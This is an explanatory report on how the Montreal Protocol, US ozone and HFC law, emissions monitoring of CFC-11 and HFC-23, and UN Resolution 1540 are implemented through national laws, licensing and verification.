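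Australia's Ozone Protection Act of 1989 controlled manufacture as well as trade. A 1995 amendment in the Federal Register of Legislation (1995) defines the protocol as the treaty "as in force for Australia". Such wording can keep a statute's references current when the treaty changes. Many chemical weapons laws became outdated when Novichok agents were added to the list of controlled chemicals.

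### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A cap makes a gas scarce and expensive in the countries that accept it. Without further rules, producers in other countries could have taken over the market, and companies might have moved their plants there. Article 4 therefore required parties to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Restrictions on exports followed.

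The consumption formula gave exporting countries another reason to stop selling to non-parties, because from 1993 a party could no longer subtract those exports from its consumption. If Alpha in the invented country sold its 120 surplus tonnes to a non-party, national consumption would be 480 + 240 = 720 tonnes, above the cap of 600. The government would have to stop the sale or take allowances away from a domestic company.

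A country that stayed out of the protocol therefore risked losing both its export market and the refrigerant for equipment it already had. The ban exempts any non-party that the parties find to be complying with the protocol. Taiwan, which is not a party, follows the meetings through a non-governmental organisation and presents its own controls to avoid trade sanctions, as Taiwan's Ministry of Environment (2024) reported after the Bangkok meeting.

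Every state had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. It is hard to tell how much the trade rules contributed to this, because developing countries also received later deadlines and, from 1990, money. The rules matter again because of HFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the 198 parties had ratified that amendment by October 2026, and its ban on HFC trade with countries that have not ratified it begins in 2033.

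The parties can also restrict trade with one of their own members. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first time they had done this to any party, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

### Title VI of the Clean Air Act

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first set company quotas in a 1988 rule, based on what each firm had made or imported in 1986. Congress wrote a full system into Title VI of the Clean Air Act in 1990. A producer needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for each kilogram it made, while an importer needed only a consumption allowance. A company that exported its gas could get consumption allowances back by proving the export.

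Companies may trade allowances, but the EPA cancels a small part of each transfer because Title VI permits trading only if it leads to a greater total reduction than would occur without it. Under the EPA's rules, every kilogram beyond a company's allowance is a separate violation, so one large shipment can expose an importer to thousands of penalties. Congress also taxed these chemicals, so prosecutors could charge smugglers with tax crimes as well. In 1996 they brought a case over a $22 million tax fraud involving CFC-12, then the largest of its kind.

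Two clauses of Title VI also tie American companies' duties to the treaty. One requires the EPA to speed up the national timetable if the parties adopt a faster one. Congress had set 2000 as the end date for CFC production, but in 1992 the parties moved their deadline to 1996, and the EPA brought the American date forward by regulation. The other clause provides that if Title VI and the protocol conflict, the stricter provision governs.

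### NRDC v. EPA

The second clause led to a lawsuit about methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers used on strawberry and tomato fields. The protocol required developed countries to stop making and importing it by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses in 2005. At most 7,659 tonnes could be new production or imports, and the rest had to come from stocks. An earlier decision allowed new production only where existing stocks were insufficient.

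The EPA wrote the same two totals into its rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that American companies held much larger stocks, so the agency should have allowed less new production. The protocol left the parties to agree on critical uses. The NRDC therefore considered their decisions part of the protocol and argued that the Clean Air Act bound the EPA to the stricter rule.

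In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol were not law that an American court could enforce against the agency. If they were, Congress would have given an international body the power to make American law, which the court thought would raise serious constitutional questions. It therefore read the decisions as political commitments. A government that objected to the extra methyl bromide could complain to the United States, but the NRDC could not use the decisions to overturn the rule.

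The ruling covers only decisions that settle details after ratification. A faster phase-out schedule still applies to American companies, because Congress told the EPA in advance to follow it. But the protocol leaves many details to later decisions, including what a licensing system should contain, and those decisions don't bind American companies until Congress or the EPA adopts them. A statute could order an agency to carry out whatever the parties decide in future, but the court's constitutional concern would apply to that order too.

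### The AIM Act

Title VI was a poor basis for limiting HFCs, which do not deplete ozone. In 2015 the EPA tried to restrict them through its power to review substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Two years later, in *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA*, the same court held that the agency could not make companies replace HFCs if they had already given up the older chemicals.

Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020 to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), with support from large American refrigerant makers. The act requires a 40% cut in HFC production and consumption from 2024 and an 85% cut by 2036, the same steps the Kigali Amendment sets for most developed countries. The EPA issues allowances every year. It based each established company's share on its three highest-volume years between 2011 and 2019, and initially set aside a small amount for newcomers.

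The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in October 2022, ten months after the AIM Act's limits began to apply to companies. By contrast, it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention before passing the law that imposed the treaty's duties on companies. Because the AIM Act does not depend on the treaty, its limits would still apply if the United States withdrew from Kigali, but they would not automatically tighten if the parties tightened the Kigali schedule.

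The EPA still needs statutory authority for each tool it uses. Its first rule under the AIM Act banned disposable refrigerant cylinders and required companies to track containers with QR codes, to make smuggling harder. Distributors and manufacturers sued, and in 2023 the appeals court struck down both measures because Congress had not authorised them. The first conviction in a case that included charges under the act came a year later. A San Diego man had smuggled HFCs and HCFCs across the border in vehicles and offered them for sale online.

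### What 100 licensing systems contain

On paper, states have adopted licensing much more widely than complete chemical weapons laws. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/35* records that 124 parties to the 1997 amendment had a licensing system in 2006. The parties declared that any member without one was in breach of Article 4B and could face the treaty's non-compliance procedure. Two years later, 159 parties had a system, according to the Secretariat's *Decision XX/14*.

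The same thing happened with HFCs. In 2023, 140 of the 155 parties to the Kigali Amendment had reported a licensing system, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/19*, which named eight countries that had not yet done so, including Indonesia. By November 2025, 162 of 169 parties had reported one, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/10* named only Djibouti and San Marino as still not having done so. San Marino had accepted the amendment in 2020.

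These counts show less than the OPCW's because they record only that a government has reported a licensing system, not what its law contains. In 2025, the Secretariat went further and compared the features of 100 systems. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, gives the main results in its *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

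| Feature | Systems out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mention mandatory reporting | 79 |
| State explicitly that exports need a licence | 70 |
| Issue a licence for each shipment | 29 |
| Are fully electronic and tied to customs clearance | 25 |
| Control goods in transit | About 25 |

The export figure raises the most concern about compliance, because Article 4B requires export licences. Some of the other 30 systems may cover exports without mentioning them explicitly, so the review does not prove that 30 countries are in breach. Licences for each shipment and electronic links to customs are only recommendations, but they close a gap in enforcement. Without them, an importer with a paper licence for 50 tonnes a year can show it at two ports and bring in more than 50 tonnes, unless somebody subtracts each delivery from the total.

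The EIA concludes that nobody can independently verify whether a party's licensing system meets the treaty's requirements. Parties must report that they have set one up, but the protocol has no procedure for checking it. The exception is some developing countries that receive money under the treaty, where consultants who verify consumption figures sometimes also examine how the government sets quotas and who may apply for a licence. Only a fifth of the countries that use little of the ozone-depleting substances go through such a check. Rich countries are not checked because they receive no money.

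Annual trade data could expose a weak licensing system, since one country's exports should match another's imports. But since 2019, between 79 and 87 parties a year have failed to report where their imports came from. Governments also report few cases of smuggling. Participants at a meeting in Nairobi in November 2025 suggested that one reason is that officials assume a seizure will make their licensing system look bad, although it may be a sign that the system works (Ozone Secretariat, *Outcomes of the informal meeting on facilitating implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, 2025). Air measurements have revealed emissions that national reports did not account for.

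The parties credit licensing with much of the protocol's success, which is plausible because a government can hardly enforce a cap at its ports without it. But CFCs also became harder to sell as substitutes spread and trade bans took effect, so counting licensing systems does not show how much of the success is due to licensing.

### The Multilateral Fund

In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs that the protocol creates for developing countries. Richer countries replenish it every three years. Much of the money goes to factories that switch to other chemicals, but the fund also supports national ozone units, the small government offices that draft the rules, propose quotas and collect companies' figures. A small country typically receives tens of thousands of dollars a year in these grants, which the fund lists under "institutional strengthening".

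The fund can also impose conditions that the treaty does not. According to UNEP, since 2013 a country applying for a new HCFC project has had to confirm that it has an enforceable licensing and quota system that can keep it within its limits for as long as the plan runs. Article 4B does not mention quotas or this test. For HFCs, the fund had approved first-stage plans in 91 countries by October 2026, at a cost of $174.5 million.

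In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Donors had said that the previous budget, nearly $1 billion, far exceeded what countries used, and the leftover money at least partly supports this claim.

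Averages do not show the problem that small countries face, however. An ozone unit and a course for customs officers cost much the same whether a country imports five tonnes or 500, as Cuba argued in the July 2026 talks. The technical panel also confirmed to Lebanon that the panel's estimates left out digital tools. Its proposed budget therefore did not include electronic licensing, which three-quarters of the reviewed systems lack or have only in part.

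### Two proposals and no decision

At their November 2025 meeting in Nairobi, the parties urged Djibouti and San Marino to report their HFC licensing systems by 31 March 2026. They postponed a wider decision on strengthening the protocol's institutions. Two proposals were under consideration a year later in Kigali, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) contains both.

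Cameroon, on behalf of the African states, wanted the Secretariat to draw up a checklist for effective licensing systems and to study the cost of free licensing software that countries could connect to customs. It also asked for a report on tracking gases through the supply chain, including sales on online marketplaces. Australia, Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland asked for a similar list of core features, but put more emphasis on what governments should do. Their draft would have asked parties to report the sources of their imports and to control trade in free trade zones. It would also have encouraged them to check companies' figures against customs data. Neither draft would have authorised inspections of national licensing systems.

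The parties still could not agree, even on voluntary tools for countries. One dispute was over whether the Secretariat should prepare detailed reports covering online marketplaces, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). They will return to the subject at their next meeting, in Nairobi from 25 to 29 October 2027.

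## Reported and measured emissions of CFC-11 and HFC-23

The Montreal Protocol has no factory inspectors, but scientists can measure the gases it controls in the atmosphere, where they stay for decades or centuries. For CFC-11 and HFC-23, they found far higher emissions than the reports implied. Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and the protocol required almost all production of it to end by 2010. HFC-23 is a waste product of making HCFC-22, which is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon.

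### From air samples to tonnes

Scientists work out global emissions from two quantities:

emissions in a year = increase in the atmosphere + amount that broke down naturally

The main HFC-23 measurements come from AGAGE, a network with stations in remote places such as Mace Head in Ireland and Cape Grim in Tasmania. Air that reaches these coasts has had time to mix, so it shows the background level rather than emissions from a nearby plant. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, give a global average of 36.8 parts per trillion for 2023, up 0.97 from the year before.

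One part per trillion of HFC-23, spread through the whole atmosphere, weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the increase was roughly 12,000 tonnes. The gas lasts about 228 years on average, so about 2,000 of the roughly 456,000 tonnes already in the air disappear each year. Adding that loss to the increase gives emissions of about 14,000 tonnes. The scientists used a fuller model, which divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and tracks the air moving between them, and estimated emissions of 14,200 tonnes, plus or minus 700.

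That margin is one standard deviation, so the true figure has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying within it. The uncertainty comes from instrument calibration, the simplified model and the gas's lifetime. Lifetime matters little for HFC-23 because so little of the gas breaks down. A 20% error in the lifetime would change the estimate by only about 400 tonnes. As a separate check, a satellite instrument recorded an average rise of 1.03 parts per trillion a year from 2012 to 2024, against 1.07 at the ground stations.

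Scientists need stations closer to industry to locate the emissions. When the wind blows from a region with leaking plants, the readings jump above the background. Scientists use weather records to calculate where the air had been in the preceding days. They start with a rough map of emissions, calculate the readings it would have produced, and adjust the map until those match the measured readings. The result depends on the wind model and on which places the wind crossed. For example, the Gosan station on the South Korean island of Jeju receives air from eastern China, but its readings provide little information about the west of the country.

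### CFC-11 and the foam factories

By the 2010s governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked it, but the leaks should have shrunk each year. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and their partners reported in *Nature* that the decline in the amount of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and thought new, unreported production was the likely cause.

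Emissions of CFC-11 were harder to infer from atmospheric measurements than those of HFC-23. CFC-11 breaks down several times faster, so the estimate depends more on its lifetime, and changes in upper-atmosphere winds can also slow the decline in its concentration. However, the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a new source in the north.

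In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used readings from monitoring stations at Gosan and on the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace 40 to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the source of the rest because large parts of the world had no suitable monitoring.

Air measurements from the two stations could not show which companies were using CFC-11, what they used it for or why. The Environmental Investigation Agency, the campaign group that later examined licensing systems, approached Chinese foam companies directly. In 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 in their foam because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

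China had already banned CFC-11, so companies were breaking an existing implementing law. The government inspected foam makers across the country, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. Officials reported finding far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied, so most of the illegal production never appeared in an official account. But by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their pre-2013 level, and emissions from eastern China had also dropped. The timing suggests that enforcement worked, although its effect cannot be separated from that of the publicity using the air data.

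China later revised its ozone regulation, effective March 2024. The new version covers HFCs, increases penalties and requires large producers to install automatic monitoring equipment connected to the authorities. It also applies to plants that generate controlled gases as a by-product, including HFC-23.

### HFC-23 and "the extent practicable"

Manufacturers make HCFC-22 by adding fluorine to chloroform. Some of the chloroform takes up too much fluorine and becomes HFC-23, in amounts equal to 1 to 4% of the HCFC-22 produced. Over a century, one tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 12,690 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020). A plant can incinerate the gas, sell it or release it.

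The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, "to the extent practicable" from 2020, or from ratification if that came later. By the end of 2023 the duty applied to every country that reported making HCFC-22. The parties have never defined the phrase or set targets, according to the head of the Ozone Secretariat in Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Incinerators installed in China in the 2000s destroyed at least 99% of the HFC-23 fed into them.

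National law therefore has to turn the treaty's phrase into a limit that a plant manager can apply. Since October 2022, a production line in the United States may emit HFC-23 equal to no more than 0.1% of the chemical it is meant to make, so a line that makes 20,000 tonnes may emit up to 20 tonnes of HFC-23. China's environment ministry repeated the treaty's phrase in a 2021 notice to companies, but also required them to keep records and to prevent releases when an incinerator is out of service.

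Governments reported that their plants generated 24,376 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023 and emitted 959, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). Emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements were 14,200 tonnes. Even after Montzka and colleagues included emissions that developed countries had reported to the UN climate convention, which covers more industrial sources, 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes remained unaccounted for.

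The gap was about as large in 2024, when governments reported emissions of 1,003 tonnes and atmospheric measurements indicated about 14,000. The measured figure comes from the latest edition of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), whose full text is due at the end of the year.

### Which countries the stations can see

Measured emissions from eastern China alone were 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while the government reported about 900 for the whole country. The difference accounts for roughly 40% of the global gap. Data from a station in Guangzhou, in southern China, gave a similar but much less certain estimate for 2021 and 2022, so the finding does not depend on Gosan alone.

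The same method showed much smaller gaps between reported and measured emissions elsewhere. The table compares measured emissions in 2023 with the largest figure the governments had reported for a recent year under either the ozone treaty or the climate convention.

| Region | Measured, tonnes | Reported, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 902 (all China) |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | 40 (2018) |
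| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20 (2022) |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | 10 (all Japan) |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |

North-western Europe released about seven times what its governments had reported, so under-reporting also happens in countries with strong institutions. Australia reported more than it released. But the regions in the table other than eastern China together account for at most about 4% of the global gap between reported and measured emissions.

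These regional estimates add up to only 43% of global emissions. No recent estimates exist for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, which also generate HFC-23. These five countries reported generating about 1,700 tonnes, or about 7% of the reported world total, which is too little to explain the roughly 8,000 tonnes of emissions that have not been located. Much of the rest must come from parts of China that measurements at Gosan do not cover, from plants or by-product that governments have not reported, or from a source that chemists have not identified.

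Reports to the two treaties also differ. The five countries reported average plant emissions of about 50 tonnes a year to the Ozone Secretariat for 2022 and 2023. Russia and the United States alone reported about 1,000 tonnes to the climate convention for 2022. Part of the difference is legitimate, because the climate figures cover more sources and some governments do not subtract the gas they destroy. Anyone checking a country's figures against atmospheric measurements first has to find out what the figures include.

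### The Clean Development Mechanism and the gap after 2014

From 1995 to 2014, reported HFC-23 emissions differed from those estimated from air measurements by only about 700 tonnes a year on average. For part of that period, plants in developing countries earned money by destroying HFC-23 under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let developed countries pay for emission cuts elsewhere and count them towards their own targets. Outside auditors had to verify the tonnes destroyed before a plant received credits for them. Destruction under the scheme approached 10,000 tonnes a year in 2010 and 2011, mostly in China, and measured global emissions fell as expected when it began.

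Payments for destroying HFC-23 had ended by the end of 2014. Stanley and colleagues calculated that emissions that year would have been 20,800 tonnes if plants had stopped destroying the gas, but atmospheric measurements indicated only 14,500 tonnes. The researchers suggest that some owners kept their incinerators running without the payments.

Reported HFC-23 emissions then fell below measured emissions. China reported that it had cut its emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. In October 2016 India ordered its producers to incinerate the gas. If both countries had achieved these cuts, global emissions would have fallen to 2,400 tonnes in 2017. Measured emissions were 12,500 tonnes higher, and they rose again in 2018. The excess from 2015 to 2017 had the same warming effect as about 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than Spain's total emissions in 2017.

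Reports appear to have become less reliable when the audits ended, but the payments stopped at the same time, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered. An owner paid for each tonne destroyed has a reason to run the incinerator and keep good records, but also to generate more waste gas, which was a common criticism of the scheme.

The Multilateral Fund has since reintroduced payments and checks at a few plants, through HFC-23 projects that require independent verification before it pays the next instalment. Mexico's reported emissions fell from 129 tonnes in 2021 to less than a kilogram in 2024, and Argentina's fell from 33 tonnes to zero. Nobody can yet compare these figures with atmospheric measurements, because neither country has the necessary monitoring.

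### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that plants destroyed less HFC-23 than governments reported. From 2015 to 2019, the gap between reported and measured emissions grew as reported destruction in developing countries grew, as one would expect if plants had vented many of the tonnes reported as destroyed. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* that parties destroyed less of the gas than they reported.

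The same data show that much of the destruction was real. Between 2015 and 2019 the gap was on average about 4,000 tonnes a year smaller than the destruction that developing countries reported. After 2019 reported destruction continued to rise while measured emissions fell, even though HCFC-22 production grew by 15%. Current emissions are about half what they would be if every plant released all its HFC-23, but the reports imply that plants release only about 4%.

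A second possibility is that some companies make HCFC-22 that no government reports. At the usual by-product rates, 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 would require between 250,000 and one million tonnes of HCFC-22. Reported world production is about 1.18 million tonnes, so unreported production would have to be at least a fifth as large. Unreported production on that scale seems unlikely, but a smaller amount could account for some of the HFC-23.

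The HFC-23 could also come from some other process. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises the parties on industry, reviewed the possible sources. Factories that turn HCFC-22 into the building blocks of Teflon may emit 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Acid and other products that leave HCFC-22 plants may release another 10 to 1,000 tonnes. Electronics, fire protection and very cold refrigeration add about 100 tonnes each. Other fluorinated gases can turn into HFC-23 in the air, but according to recent laboratory work this produces less than 215 tonnes a year. Including the emissions that governments report, all known industrial sources total 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. An unknown source would also have had to appear around 2015 and grow by more than 10,000 tonnes within five years, and the panel found no source that did.

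The cause remains unresolved. The evidence favours the first explanation for at least a large part of the gap, but the treaty's two expert panels have not endorsed it. The scientists state that the air data do not show why emissions continue. The industry panel questions only whether the reports are complete. Its terms of reference bar it from judging the success of national plans or regulations, so we can infer little about its members' views from its caution.

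### How a plant can report zero

A plant operator can report a false total without lying. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel gives the example of an operator who tests the main vent four times a year, each time while the incinerator happens to be running. The operator finds no HFC-23 and reports zero, although the plant released gas whenever the incinerator was off. The panel adds that a plant may also overlook storage tanks and waste water. At a Dutch plant in Dordrecht, the waste gas could not always reach the incinerator during start-ups and shutdowns, and the plant released it until a new system solved the problem at the end of 2023.

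Calculation methods can also leave out emissions. Indian producers add the HFC-23 they send to the incinerator to the change in their stocks. This formula counts gas that reached a meter or a tank, so it would miss anything that escaped earlier. India reports zero emissions from its plants. Aircraft measurements in the summer of 2016 suggested that Indian plants were releasing much of their HFC-23, but the government did not yet require incineration, so the measurements do not disprove the later reports.

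China calculates its HFC-23 emissions by subtracting the gas that companies destroyed, sold, converted or stored from the gas they generated. Both numbers are large and the difference is small, so even a modest error matters. Chinese plants reportedly generated about 19,200 tonnes in 2023. If that figure was 5% too low, it missed about 960 tonnes, more than the country's total reported emissions. An error of that size still could not explain the readings from eastern China, which would require about a quarter of the gas to be missing from the accounts.

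Since 2021 China's environment ministry has sent experts every year to every company that makes HCFC-22. Technical experts examine the measurements and incinerators, and financial experts check sales and stocks. Until recently they had no common rule for estimating emissions. Some companies did not take daily samples because the gas at the sampling point contains dangerous hydrofluoric acid, and in those cases the experts chose another method. A technical standard in force since 1 March 2026 requires either daily sampling or a calculation from the chloroform the plant consumed. Published air measurements end in 2024, so they cannot yet show whether the standard has made a difference.

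### From a region to a responsible company

Air measurements are independent of company and government reports, and they include emissions from undeclared plants. They can show that a reported global total is wrong, that a region emits more than its country reports, and whether emissions fall after a government acts. Most figures on national laws in the chemical weapons regime have no comparable check.

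Measurements from a station hundreds of kilometres away cannot show which of three plants in the same industrial district left its incinerator off, or whether a release was accidental or deliberate, and results usually appear a year or more later. A high reading also does not prove a breach of law. Hardly anyone could make CFC-11 legally by 2013, so evidence of new production was close to evidence of a crime. Companies may still make HCFC-22 as a raw material, however, and a treaty that requires destruction only "to the extent practicable" allows some HFC-23.

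To act against a company, a government needs records and inspectors with a right to enter the plant. European Union law also requires anyone who wants to sell fluorinated gases there to identify the plant they came from, even if it is abroad, and show that it destroyed or recovered its HFC-23. Importers therefore have to obtain evidence that the foreign government may never have published.

The parties discussed the discrepancy again in Kigali in November 2026. They encouraged governments to share air measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for further analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reported. They also considered new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries and took no decision.

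## Security Council Resolution 1540: laws required of every state

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540*, adopted on 28 April 2004, requires all states to pass laws that ban the private acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and control the materials that go into them. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which bind only governments that chose to join them, the resolution binds every state without signature or ratification.

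The Council's power to require these laws comes from the UN Charter, which every member state accepted when it joined. Chapter VII lets the Council order measures once it has found a threat to international peace, and under Article 25 members agree to carry out its decisions. The preamble of Resolution 1540 states that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is such a threat. The Council was concerned about smugglers as well as terrorists, since the network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had come to light only months earlier.

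As with a treaty, companies have no duties under the resolution until a national law creates them. A country's parliament may still have to pass that law, but it did not get to decide whether the country should take on the obligation.

### Paragraphs 1, 2 and 3

Paragraph 1 bars governments from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles and drones designed to deliver them. A government can comply by withholding that support.

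Paragraph 2 requires criminal law or something close to it. Each state must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. The resolution defines a non-state actor as any individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state, which includes ordinary companies as well as terrorist groups.

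Paragraph 3 affects businesses that have no interest in weapons. Suppose a vaccine company keeps anthrax cultures. Under paragraph 3(a), its government must have measures to account for such materials and secure them, which in practice means making the company keep an inventory. Paragraph 3(b) requires physical protection, such as locks and guards. Under 3(c), customs officers and police must be able to detect smuggling and illegal brokering. Paragraph 3(d) requires export controls, including checks on the end user, and penalties for violating them. It also affects firms that only transport or finance the exports, because the state must control transit, trans-shipment through its ports, and the financing and transport of exports that would contribute to proliferation.

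Paragraph 3 does not mention non-state actors. As worded, its controls should also stop sales to a foreign government's weapons programme. Pakistan, then a Council member, argued however that the preamble limited the resolution to terrorists and other non-state actors.

### What "appropriate effective" leaves open

The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective", though both words appear throughout paragraphs 2 and 3. It sets no minimum sentence for possessing a biological weapon. For breaches of export controls, it lets each state choose between criminal and civil penalties. A small island with one port and a country with a large machine-tool industry have the same duty on paper, and each can argue that its own system, modest or elaborate, is appropriate.

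"Appropriate" allows laws to vary with a country's size and legal traditions, but "effective" suggests that they should be judged by their results. The Council gave nobody the job of judging them, so for most purposes each government judges its own laws.

The definition of "related materials" leaves another gap. It covers materials, equipment and technology that appear in relevant treaties and arrangements or on national control lists, but the resolution does not name the arrangements. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common lists of nuclear goods, is an obvious candidate, but about three-quarters of countries do not belong to it. Paragraph 6 only "recognizes the utility" of national control lists and calls on states to develop them when necessary. States must therefore control exports but are only encouraged to list the goods they control. In a country without a list,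 an exporter of valves or vacuum pumps cannot reliably know whether a shipment needs a licence, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the exporter should have known.

The resolution is no more specific about how states should tell companies what the law requires. Paragraph 8(d) only calls on states to find appropriate ways to do so. According to Pakistan's delegate, only paragraphs 1 to 5, which begin with the word "decides", created binding duties.

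### The Council as world legislature

The Security Council usually deals with a particular conflict or country, for example by imposing sanctions, but Resolution 1540 names no country and its duties have no end date. Many governments objected to it during the drafting because it resembles a statute. The Council had already ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a second such resolution within three years made the practice look less exceptional.

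At the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's delegate, Munir Akram, endorsed what he called the general view that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". He said that the 15-member Council was not a representative body, and that five of its members kept nuclear weapons and could veto any attempt to enforce their own disarmament obligations. He also complained that the five had worked on the draft among themselves for a long time before the rest saw it. Pakistan wanted negotiations on proper treaties, which would relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities".

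France, which spoke before Pakistan, defended the resolution as filling a gap in the existing regime, now that terrorists and trafficking networks had added to the danger. The United States, which spoke after Pakistan, said that every state needed adequate controls, whether or not it had joined a given treaty or supplier group. Waiting for treaties would have left out states that stay outside them, such as Pakistan, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

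The sponsors also assured members that the resolution did not prescribe specific legislation. Each state would review its own laws and decide what it had to add, in the way that best suited its legal system. This discretion did not resolve Pakistan's objection, which was to the lack of consent. A state can choose how to legislate and still be obliged to do so, as under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

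The sponsors' changes to the text probably did more to win votes. Paragraph 5 protects the rights and duties of parties to the three main weapons treaties. Other amendments made clear that no state had to join a treaty and that the resolution did not apply to past events. The second point mattered to Pakistan so soon after the Khan affair. All 15 members, including Pakistan, voted in favour. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, concluded that the final version had dealt with many of the concerns. It suggested that the remaining distrust might have more to do with the process than the outcome.

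Resolution 1540 created a committee to oversee implementation for "no longer than two years", a limit Pakistan cited as a reason for its support. But the Council has kept renewing the committee's mandate, most recently until November 2032, and no treaty has replaced the resolution.

### What an X in the matrix means

The 1540 Committee consists of all 15 Council members. It keeps a table for each country, called a matrix, with fields for the elements of the resolution. According to the Committee's *1540 Matrices*, a small group of experts who work for the Committee prepares each matrix, mainly from the country's reports. They add other official information, including what the government has told international organisations. The country can comment on the draft. Once the contents are agreed, the Committee approves the matrix and, with the country's consent, publishes it.

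A field can contain one of these entries:

- X: the Committee considers that the state has taken required steps or has cited a specific law or executive practice as evidence of them.
- ?: the law or measure that the state cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant.
- NA: the field does not apply, because the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities.
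- Blank: the Committee has too little information to enter an X or a question mark.

A state can receive an X in the Committee's matrix without having met its obligation. A statute that bans biological weapons but carries a trivial fine could receive one, as could a good statute that no prosecutor has ever used. A blank may mean only that the state never reported a law it has. The Committee therefore uses the matrices to organise information and find out where states need help, and insists that they are not a tool for measuring compliance.

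The disclaimer also has a political purpose. States supply most of the evidence and have to agree to publication, and few would cooperate if the table could be used to show they had broken their obligations. As a result, nobody in the UN system grades the laws that the Council ordered states to pass.

The records are also uneven. A country with no nuclear facilities may have blank fields because it never declared in the required form that it had none. The experts probably have the least evidence on biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body like the OPCW or the International Atomic Energy Agency whose files they could consult.

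According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), the Committee's 2022 review found that states had made significant progress but that full implementation remained a long-term task. By November 2025, 185 states had submitted at least one report to the Committee, however old, and eight had submitted none. The Committee's experts can look for newer laws in other official sources, but they depend on governments to explain how an agency uses its powers or whether a draft has become law.

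### The Peddling Peril Index

Outside the UN, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, grades countries on how well they control trade in goods useful for weapons. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) ranks 200 countries, territories and other entities using 104 indicators. Most indicators add points, nine subtract them, and experts can add or subtract more in two rounds of judgement.

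The indicators belong to five areas with different weights. Enforcement and the prevention of proliferation financing, meaning payments for weapons-related purchases, count twice as much as legislation. Out of 1,300 points, the weights work out as follows:

| Area | Maximum points | Average share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 200 | 63% |
| International commitment | 100 | 58% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | 54% |
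| Enforcement | 400 | 42% |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 400 | 30% |

The average country scored 579 points, or 45% of the total, up from 546 in the 2021 edition. If all five areas counted equally, the average would be about 49%, so the weighting lowers it somewhat, but it would be below half either way. France came first with 1,083 points, ahead of the United States and the United Kingdom. Of the 200 countries, 121 received less than half the points.

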